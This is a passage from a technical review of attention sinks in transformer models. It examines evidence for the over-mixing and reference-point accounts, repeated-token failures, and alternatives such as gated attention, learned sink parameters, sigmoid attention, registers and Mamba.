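If sinks prevent over-mixing, they should be more common in models trained on longer texts. Barbero and colleagues trained models with about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each, using context lengths of 128, 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens. Every training step processed the same number of tokens, regardless of context length. At a length of 128, there were almost no sinks. They became much more common as the length increased, although all the models reached similar validation losses.

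The researchers varied the context length directly, so this result is better evidence of a cause than a comparison of existing models would be. But it does not show that over-mixing is the reason. The no-op explanation predicts the same trend, because a head that should have no effect has more irrelevant tokens to avoid in a longer text.

An experiment by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, described in the previous section, is harder to reconcile with over-mixing. Models trained to predict only tokens far into a text formed few sinks, with little or no increase in perplexity, even though over-mixing should be most severe at those positions. A long context is therefore not enough to produce sinks, and predicting tokens near the beginning of a text seems to matter too.

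For model size, Barbero and colleagues compared three Llama 3.1 models on 170 prompts. They counted heads that gave BOS an average weight above 0.8:

| Model | Layers | Heads | Heads with a strong sink | Other heads per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 45.97% | 17.3 |
| 70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73.49% | 17.0 |
| 405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78.29% | 27.8 |

The last column, calculated from the others, shows that each layer of the 70B model has about as many heads without a strong sink as a layer of the 8B model, although it has twice as many heads overall. Additional heads may be more specialized and so have something to contribute at fewer tokens. That would raise the sink rate whether or not larger models are at greater risk of over-mixing.

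The models come from the same family, so differences in training are less likely to explain the trend. But there are only three, and depth, width and the number of heads all increase together. Training models that differ only in depth would test the over-mixing account more directly, because depth has the clearest effect in the bound.

### Training with and without a fixed BOS token

A trained model can rely on a sink even if a good model doesn't need one. Barbero and colleagues showed this in experiments with BOS. They trained models with 120 million parameters on 30 billion tokens, in sequences of 2,048 tokens that usually contained several documents. In some runs, tokens could attend to earlier documents in the sequence. In others, a mask restricted them to their own document, plus BOS if it was always the first token in the sequence.

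| BOS in training | Attention across documents | BOS at test time | Sink rate | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always first | Yes | Yes | 90.84% | 2.69 |
| Always first | Yes | No | 0.05% | 7.56 |
| None | Yes | No | 65.15% | 2.70 |
| Always first | No | Yes | 90.56% | 2.67 |
| Always first | No | No | 0.00% | 7.78 |
| None | No | No | 28.23% | 2.67 |

In a model trained with BOS always first, removing BOS eliminated the sink and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56, an increase in perplexity from about 15 to about 1,900. But a model trained without BOS reached a loss of 2.70 and formed a sink on whatever token came first, so a model needs BOS only if it has learned to depend on it.

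Xiao and colleagues found the same contrast when they trained two models with 160 million parameters, one in the usual way and one with an extra learned token at the start of every text. With only recent tokens in the cache, the standard model had a perplexity of 27.87 and the other had 1,235. Keeping the first token as well brought these down to 18.49 and 18.01, and with the first four tokens kept, the two models' perplexities were almost the same. The learned token made streaming slightly easier, but losing it harmed the model much more than losing the first token harmed the standard model.

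Models with very different sink rates can be equally good. When tokens could attend only to their own document, the sink rate was 28.23% without BOS and 90.56% with BOS in first place, but both models had a loss of 2.67. Barbero and colleagues conclude that sinks seem to form inevitably during training and describe them as necessary for learning from long texts. The results do not fully support this, because all the models in the table that were tested as they had been trained had sinks, so the comparison cannot show how well a model could do without any.

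To test whether models need sinks, researchers have to prevent sinks from forming throughout training, so that the model can learn an alternative. Removing sinks from a trained model measures only how much that model depends on them. Some models trained with another way for heads to output almost nothing perform well without sinks, which is evidence that sinks are not necessary in general.

### Compression in the middle layers

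In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) extend the over-mixing account to the whole depth of a model. They propose that early layers mix information broadly, middle layers (from about 20% to 85% of the model's depth) use sinks to stop most of this mixing, and late layers refine the prediction with heads that attend to specific positions, such as the previous token. They measured mixing by how widely heads spread their attention. This score was above 0.7 in early layers and fell sharply when massive activations appeared.

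They connect this with compression valleys, which are groups of middle layers where the vectors of all tokens, taken together, vary mostly along a few directions. The link is a short piece of algebra. Let $c$ be the squared length of the first token's vector divided by the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Let $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measure how closely the other vectors align with the first. The share of the total squared length that lies along the most important direction is then at least

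$$\frac{c + \alpha}{c + 1}.$$

This follows from measuring how much of each vector lies along the first token's direction, since the most important direction must account for at least as much. If the first token's vector has length 100 and the 1,000 tokens after it have vectors of length 1, then $c = 10$ and the most important direction's share is at least 91%, even with $\alpha = 0$.

The term "compression" can be misleading because the first token dominates the measure. In the same example, the measure would still indicate strong compression even if the 1,000 text tokens pointed in as many different directions as before. The theorem therefore does not show that the model has compressed information about the text. Leaving the first token out of the calculation would be a better test. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also report that simple classifiers work best on vectors from the middle of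 a model, but those vectors could be useful for reasons unrelated to the first token.

Researchers tested the role of massive activations in LLaMA3 8B by removing the first MLP layer's contribution to the BOS token. The sink rate, normally between 0.85 and 1.0, fell to zero, and the compression disappeared. In Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, massive activations build up in several stages, and the researchers had to remove all of them to eliminate the compression. They also report exceptions in which sinks persisted without compression. These ablations are strong evidence of how LLaMA3 8B produces its sinks. Testing whether the sinks benefit the model by stopping mixing in the middle layers would require removing them in those layers alone and measuring the loss.

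The proposed phases also do not fit every comparison. In the Llama 3.1 models, Barbero and colleagues found that middle layers appeared more active than others. But they used a threshold of 0.8 for a sink, while Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues used 0.3, so a head could count as a sink in one study and as active in the other.

### The sink as a reference point

*What are you sinking?* (2025) proposes that a sink gives the model a fixed point from which to locate other tokens. Directions and distances in a high-dimensional space are hard to interpret without a shared reference frame, and on this account, training produces sinks because they provide one. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* calls this view geometric anchoring. It describes research in which the first token's position signal guides how the position signals of later tokens form, and in which tokens nearly perpendicular to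 the sink carry more information.

The first token's stable key makes the reference-point account plausible. Gu and colleagues found that this key is shorter than those of other tokens, so its high attention scores come from its direction. A head could use the angle between its query and this fixed key to compare the current token with a standard that is the same in every text. But a stable key would also help a head that only needs somewhere to put unused attention, so stability alone does not favor the reference-point account.

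The two accounts predict different results if researchers change the direction of the first token's key but keep each head's attention to that token the same. The model should keep working if the sink only absorbs attention, but the relationships between other tokens should become distorted if those tokens depend on the sink's direction as a reference. The geometric observations in the survey are compatible with both predictions.

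*What are you sinking?* also defines a sink in a way that makes its results harder to compare with other work. A token counts as a sink if enough tokens, typically 30% to 50%, attend to it with a weight above a threshold. The threshold is usually the 90th percentile of the attention weights, so it varies by model. If a head spread its attention evenly over 64 tokens, the first token would reach this threshold for about 30% of them and almost qualify as a sink, but it would be far below the limit in Gu and colleagues' measure.

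### Repeated tokens that become sinks by mistake

Unwanted sinks can also cause failures. Language models asked to repeat a single word many times often stop and produce unrelated text. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traces this failure to the mechanism that recognizes the first token. In Llama 2, the first attention layer marks the first token, and a few neurons in the next layer's MLP then enlarge its residual vector. Long runs of a repeated word activate the same neurons.

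The averaging formula explains the mistake. In the first layer, all copies of a word have the same value vector $v$, because Llama adds positions only to queries and keys. When the word comes first in a text, it can attend only to itself, so its attention output in each head is exactly $v$. If five other tokens precede 500 copies of the word and all attention scores are equal, the last copy gives about 1% of its attention to those five tokens and the rest to the copies. Its output is then very close to $v$, and the next layer can no longer distinguish it from a first token.

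Yona and colleagues prove a similar result for the whole network. If the beginning of a text stays fixed and the number of copies of a word after it grows without limit, the final vector of the last copy converges to the vector it would have in a text consisting only of that word. The model then predicts what might follow the word with no context, and the instruction to repeat it loses its influence. The sink on BOS also cannot prevent this over-mixing, because BOS receives a smaller share of the attention as the copies accumulate.

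This is consistent with the sink rate of zero that Gu and colleagues measured for a text of one repeated token, because no token in that text stands out. In Yona and colleagues' examples, the copies come after other words and resemble a first token, while those words do not.

Yona and colleagues tested the role of the neurons by setting the neurons' outputs to zero in Llama 2 while it processed 1,200 repetitions of individual words. The unusually long residual vectors became much shorter for both the repeated words and BOS. The researchers found similar patterns in LLaMa-1, LLaMa-3 and Mistral. They also produced false sinks with groups of similar tokens, so a filter that detects only repeated words would miss some of these inputs. A targeted correction to the mechanism reduced both failures without lowering the model's performance on other tasks.

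## What happens when heads get another way to stay silent

If heads attend to the first token to add nothing, a model with a more direct way to add nothing should lose its sink without performing worse. Testing this requires training a model with the alternative from the start, because a trained model already depends on its sink. Several groups have done so since 2023. In language models, the sink usually shrinks or disappears without hurting performance, but some heads keep attending to the first token. Results from vision transformers and Mamba, a type of model without softmax attention, are harder to reconcile with the prediction.

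The alternatives also replace different functions of the sink. If the sink's value vector also adds a constant to the residual stream, an alternative that only absorbs attention weight may not remove the sink.

### An extra term in the softmax denominator

The simplest change, which Evan Miller proposed in the essay *Attention Is Off By One* (2023), adds 1 to the denominator of softmax:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{1 + \sum_{m \le i} \exp(s_{im})}$$

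This has the same effect as adding a token with a score of 0 and a value vector of zero. The weights of the real tokens now sum to less than 1, and the sum falls if all the scores fall.

Suppose a head can attend to ten tokens, all irrelevant and all with scores of −5. Ordinary softmax gives each a weight of 0.1, however low their shared score is. With the added 1, the denominator is $1 + 10 \times 0.0067 = 1.067$, so each token gets about 0.0063 and all ten together get 0.063. If the value vectors have norm 2, the head's output has a norm of at most 0.13, compared with at most 2 under ordinary softmax, so the head is nearly silent without needing a sink. If one token then matches the query and its score rises to 4, its weight becomes $54.6/55.7 = 0.98$.

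The added 1 works less well in long texts. With 1,000 irrelevant tokens at a score of −5, the total weight is 0.87, and the scores would have to fall to about −9.9 to bring it down to 0.05. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models replace the 1 with $\exp(b)$, where $b$ is a learned number for each head. A head can then raise $b$ instead of lowering all its scores. As *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* shows, the total weight on real tokens becomes

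$$\frac{1}{1 + \exp(b - L_i)}, \qquad L_i = \log \sum_{m \le i} \exp(s_{im}).$$

This is the same sigmoid function that describes a head with an empty first token, except that $b$ replaces the first token's score. That score depends on the query, while $b$ is the same for every token. The neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found in GPT-2 turn a head off by making the query match the BOS key. With $b$ instead, such neurons would have to lower the scores of all real tokens, because they could not change $b$.

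### Key and value biases

Sun, Chen and colleagues gave each head in GPT-2 a learned key $k'$ and a learned value vector $v'$, which act like a token that is always available:

$$r_i = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k'/\sqrt{d})\, v' + \sum_{j \le i} \exp(s_{ij})\, v_j}{\exp(q_i \cdot k'/\sqrt{d}) + \sum_{j \le i} \exp(s_{ij})}$$

The extra term now depends on the query, which makes it a closer substitute for a BOS token than a fixed $b$. The model performed about as well as standard GPT-2 and had no massive activations. As noted earlier, though, we cannot tell from this change whether the effect comes from having a place for surplus attention or from adding a constant.

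Gu and colleagues tested the effects of a learned key and a learned value separately in their small language models. When they kept the learned key but fixed its value vector at zero, the attention moved from the first token to the learned key. When they added only a learned value vector to the output, the first token remained a sink. They conclude that a sink acts like a key bias, which stores surplus attention and need not contribute to the output.

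### Sigmoid attention

Sigmoid attention removes the competition between tokens by calculating each weight separately:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-s_{ij})}$$

With sigmoid attention, ten tokens with scores of −5 receive a total weight of 0.067, almost the same as when 1 is added to the softmax denominator. The two methods differ when many tokens match. Ten tokens with scores of 4 receive a total weight of 9.8 with sigmoid attention, whereas softmax with the added 1 keeps the total below 1.

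Gu and colleagues found no sinks in models of up to 1 billion parameters with this form of attention, as long as they did not normalize the weights. Guo and colleagues' toy models with ReLU attention had none either. Both changes remove the requirement that the weights sum to 1, but they also let a head reduce its output by lowering its scores. These results therefore cannot show whether the requirement alone causes sinks or whether a head must also need a small output.

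### Clipping and gating

Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, wanted to remove extreme activations, which make it difficult to store a model's internal values with fewer bits. They suspected that these activations arise because heads try to do nothing. Softmax can never give a token a weight of exactly zero, so training keeps pushing the scores further apart. Their first remedy, clipped softmax, stretches the weights slightly and cuts off whatever falls outside the range from 0 to 1:

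$$A'_{ij} = \text{clip}\big((\zeta - \gamma)\, A_{ij} + \gamma,\; 0,\; 1\big), \qquad \gamma \le 0,\; \zeta \ge 1.$$

With $\gamma = -0.03$ and $\zeta = 1$, every weight below about 0.029 becomes exactly zero, so a head that spreads its attention evenly over 100 tokens adds nothing. If there are only ten tokens, an even spread leaves each with a weight of 0.073 after clipping. To silence nine of them, the head must still give the tenth a weight of at least 0.74 before clipping, and that token needs a short value vector to keep the head's output small. Clipping therefore removes the need for extreme scores, but a head still needs a sink when the text is short.

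The second remedy multiplies the head's output by a gate, a learned factor between 0 and 1:

$$\tilde{r}_i = g_i\, r_i, \qquad g_i = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-w \cdot x_i)},$$

where $x_i$ is the current token's residual vector and $w$ is a learned vector. (Some versions also add a constant inside the exponential or use a separate factor for each entry of the output.) Bondarenko and colleagues tested both remedies on BERT, OPT language models and vision transformers. They report much smaller extreme activations, with performance that was maintained or sometimes better. Their main measurements concern activations rather than attention to the first token, so they support the idea that heads need a way to do nothing more directly than they test the fate of the sink.

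Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined the sink itself in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*. They compared gates of many forms and in many positions, using dense models with 1.7 billion parameters and mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion. Adding a sigmoid gate to each head's output consistently improved performance, greatly reduced attention to the first token, and helped the models handle texts longer than those in training. This matched the prediction, at a much larger scale than in the earlier experiments.

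However, the improvement does not show that the sink had been harmful. Qiu and colleagues attribute the gains to the gate adding a nonlinear step between the value and output matrices and suppressing many outputs depending on the current token. The nonlinear step could improve the model even if the sink had been harmless.

A gate also can't do everything that a sink does. Its value depends only on the current token's residual vector, whereas attention to a sink also depends on the keys of earlier tokens. Gemma's apostrophe head is in the first layer, where "m" has the same residual vector whether or not an apostrophe comes before it, so a gate would give it the same factor in both cases. To add a large vector after an apostrophe and almost nothing otherwise, the head would still need a sink or something similar. A learned sink parameter would work for this head, because an apostrophe raises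 $L_i$ above $b$.

### Silent heads without a first-token sink

*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* compared the attention patterns of finished models and found no first-token sink in those with a learned sink parameter or a gate. It also projected queries and keys from samples of 2,000 tokens onto two dimensions. In ordinary models, the queries clustered near the first token's key, and the other keys lay far from it. In models with a sink parameter or a gate, the queries and keys were both more spread out.

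The study argues that a first-token sink limits how precisely a head can distinguish between relevant tokens, because its queries have to stay close to one key. This could explain why models without sinks do better on long texts. The projections are consistent with the argument but do not test it, because the models differ in many other ways and a two-dimensional projection can leave out most of the variation in the vectors.

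The study's measurements of how much each head contributes are more relevant to the prediction. For gpt-oss-20B, it averaged the share of attention that real tokens receive, and for Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, it averaged the gate values. In both models, some heads had consistently high averages and many others had very low ones, as in LLaMA-3.1-8B. In models the researchers trained themselves, this imbalance grew early in training and then leveled off, whichever of the three kinds of attention the model used.

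Heads therefore continued to suppress much of their output after the first-token sink disappeared, as expected if the sink had served that purpose. The evidence from the gated model is less direct, because a low gate value does not guarantee a small output. A head with a gate of 0.1 and value vectors ten times as long would add as much as a head with a fully open gate. Measuring output norms, ideally alongside an ablation, would settle whether the gated heads add little.

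### Learned sinks in current models

Large models now use both alternatives. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* lists DeepSeek-V4 and gpt-oss as models with a learned sink parameter, and Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 as models with gates. Developers may have chosen these designs for stability, long texts or easier compression rather than because the sink itself did harm.

The Chinese company MiniMax tried the learned parameter and rejected it. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model in which each token attends to only 16 blocks of 128 tokens, selected by a small additional component. Nothing forced this component to include the first block, but it selected that block with high probability throughout the model. Every head shown from two sampled layers gave the first token a substantial share of attention. A sink can therefore form even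 when the model selects which parts of the text to attend to.

Lai and colleagues then added a sink parameter like that of gpt-oss to a 16-layer pilot model with 10.5 billion parameters, 1.5 billion of them active per token. In some heads, the sink parameter absorbed most of the surplus attention. In several others it received little, and the first token remained the main sink. Perplexity on tasks for AI agents did not improve consistently, so the team left the sink parameter out of the final design.

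This result does not fit the simplest version of the prediction, but there are at least three possible explanations:

- The heads may need a threshold that varies with the current token, which the first token's key can provide and a fixed $b$ cannot.
- The first token may have a value vector of ordinary size in these heads, so that it supplies a constant as well as absorbing attention.
- Either sink may work equally well, and training may simply have settled on the one that became useful first.

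Adding a learned key with a zero value vector, as in Gu and colleagues' experiment, would test the first explanation, because such a key adds a threshold that depends on the query but no constant. Measuring the first token's value vector in the affected heads would test the second. The third is harder to exclude, and if it is correct, a sink's survival is weak evidence that the model needs it.

### Gates and a global pathway in vision transformers

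An experiment by Fesser and colleagues illustrates how a model can ignore an alternative that would work. In their broadcast task, each token must receive information from one source token. They added a global pathway, which pools all the tokens into a single vector and returns it to each token:

$$g = \sum_j \pi_j W_V\, x_j, \qquad x_i \leftarrow x_i + \text{attention output} + \gamma_i\, W_O\, g.$$

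The learned weights $\pi_j$ sum to 1, and $\gamma_i$ is a gate for the receiving token. The pooled vector does not belong to any token, so a head cannot attend to it.

With the pathway alone, the second attention layer still gave its main sink an average weight of 0.91, the same as before. When the researchers added a training penalty on the part of the attention output that all tokens share, the weight fell to 0.06 and the error hardly changed (0.144 compared with 0.140). In a simpler version of the pathway with the same penalty, removing the second layer's attention output had no effect on the error, but removing the pathway raised it from 0.365 to 1.654. The model relied fully on the pathway only when training discouraged the old solution.

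Fesser and colleagues also trained large vision transformers for 50 passes through the ImageNet collection of photographs. They counted the null and broadcast sinks in each model. To compare the models' usefulness, they trained simple classifiers on the models' outputs. ADE20K and VOC12 are tests of labeling image regions, scored from 0 to 1:

| Model | Null sinks per image | Broadcast sinks per image | ImageNet accuracy | ADE20K | VOC12 |
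|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.25 | 0.09 | 60.2% | 0.212 | 0.601 |
| Gate | 0.00 | 3.80 | 61.0% | 0.216 | 0.595 |
| Global pathway and penalty | 0.00 | 0.04 | 54.9% | 0.181 | 0.527 |
| Gate, global pathway and penalty | 0.03 | 0.53 | 60.6% | 0.217 | 0.610 |

The gate eliminated null sinks, as predicted, but broadcast sinks became about 40 times as common. Adding the pathway and penalty to the gated model reduced the number of broadcast sinks by 86%. The model with the fewest sinks performed worst on all three tests, so having few sinks is not a sign of a good model.

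The fall in null sinks is less certain than the rise in broadcast sinks. Under the stricter count mentioned earlier, which requires all tokens to attend strongly to a sink, the standard model had almost no null sinks for the gate to remove, but broadcast sinks still rose from 0.02 to 1.56.

It is also unclear whether all of these new sinks broadcast anything. The classification depends on the length of the sink's value vector, but the gate acts later, on the head's output. A head whose gate is nearly closed can attend to a token with a long value vector and add almost nothing, yet the sink would still count as a broadcast sink. Measuring the output after the gate would distinguish such heads from those that add a shared vector.

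The comparison is also limited because each row describes a single trained model. In addition, the two models with the pathway started with much larger scaling factors on their attention and MLP outputs, which may partly explain how they differ from the other two models.

### Registers

Registers give heads somewhere else to attend but leave softmax unchanged. In DINOv2-G, the sinks that moved to the registers still fell into the null and broadcast groups, so registers change where a sink forms without removing the reasons for it. A BOS token plays a similar role in a language model, except that the causal mask prevents it from collecting information about the text.

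Fesser and colleagues compared registers and gates in a separate set of vision transformers, with three training runs for each design and 100 passes through the data. The table shows averages over the three runs, with the version of the gate that has a separate factor for each entry:

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | ADE20K | VOC12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.4% | 0.166 | 0.438 |
| Four registers | 69.3% | 0.187 | 0.499 |
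| Gate | 69.5% | 0.186 | 0.480 |
| Gate and four registers | 69.4% | 0.200 | 0.522 |

The region-labeling scores are not comparable with those in the previous table because the testing procedure was different. Accuracy on whole images barely changed, but registers and the gate each improved region labeling, and using both worked best. If registers helped only by giving heads a way to stay silent, a gate should have made them largely unnecessary. That they still helped alongside a gate suggests that they also do something else, such as keeping information about the whole image out of the tokens that represent its parts.

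### First-token attraction in Mamba

*First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues, 2026) reports a first-token sink in Falcon-Mamba-7B. Mamba models update a hidden state at each token and don't use softmax attention, so the finding is surprising if sinks result from the need to distribute a fixed amount of attention.

Their definition of attention is different from the one used for transformers. A Mamba layer's output can be written as a sum over earlier tokens, $y_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} x_j$, with a separate coefficient for each of the layer's channels. For an earlier token $j$ in channel $c$, the coefficient is

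$$A^{c}_{ij} = (x_i^\top S\, x_j)\; \Delta_c(x_j)\; \exp\Big(-a_c \sum_{k=j+1}^{i} \Delta_c(x_k)\Big),$$

where $S$ is a learned matrix, $\Delta_c$ is a positive step size that depends on the token, and $a_c$ is a positive number that determines how quickly earlier tokens fade. These coefficients can be negative, and they do not have to sum to 1. All of them can be close to zero, so a channel can stay silent without a sink.

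Nguyen and colleagues counted a channel as having a sink if its average coefficient for the first token exceeded 0.3. They used 170 texts of 16 tokens and sampled 200 of the 4,096 channels in each layer. The share of channels with a sink rose with depth, and the first token had the highest score of any position. But the 0.3 threshold comes from transformers, where it means 30% of a token's attention. In this model it is only the size of a coefficient, and other tokens in the same channel could have larger ones. They applied softmax to the coefficients when drawing attention maps, so the weights shown sum to 1 even though the model's own coefficients do not.

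They explain the effect with a mathematical model that treats the layers as continuous time and keeps every token's vector at length 1. In a simplified case with the same parameters in every layer and channel, they prove that the other tokens' vectors converge to the first token's vector or its opposite from almost all starting points. The first token has this influence because it receives nothing from later tokens, as in a transformer with a causal mask.

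This theorem concerns the tokens' vectors and does not explain why the coefficients for the first token should be large. If all tokens have converged to the same vector, the first two factors in the formula are the same for every earlier token. Only the exponential factor differs, and it is smallest for the first token because that token is the furthest away. The high coefficients in Falcon-Mamba must therefore have another cause, such as an unusually large step size at the first token.

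In this theorem, the first token draws the other tokens together, which is also nearly the opposite of a sink's role in the over-mixing account, where attention to the first token keeps them distinct. Falcon-Mamba's first token may well have a special role, but the evidence does not show that it serves as a place for unused attention.

### Separating the functions of the sink

The changes to language models differ in whether they keep the sum at 1 and in what can make a head silent:

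| Change | Weights of real tokens sum to 1 | New way to reduce the output | Adds a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added 1 or learned sink parameter | No | Low scores for all tokens | No |
| Learned key with zero value vector | No | Low scores, or a query that matches the learned key | No |
| Learned value vector only | Yes | None | Yes |
| Sigmoid attention | No | Low scores for all tokens | No |
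| Output gate | Yes | Current token's residual vector | No |

The gate is the most informative comparison because it leaves softmax unchanged. In Qiu and colleagues' models, the attention weights still had to sum to 1, but the heads gave the first token far less attention. That constraint alone therefore isn't enough to produce strong sinks. They seem to form when a head has to distribute all its attention and has no other way to keep its output small.

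Gu and colleagues' biases can absorb attention in place of a sink without replacing the constant that a sink adds to the head's output, at least in small language models. The global pathway isolates a different function, distributing shared information, but only in vision transformers and with a penalty that encourages its use.

None of these changes shows why a small output is useful. A head might have nothing relevant to add at most tokens, or the model might need to limit mixing between tokens. A gate would help in both cases, so the disappearance of the sink fits both explanations equally well.
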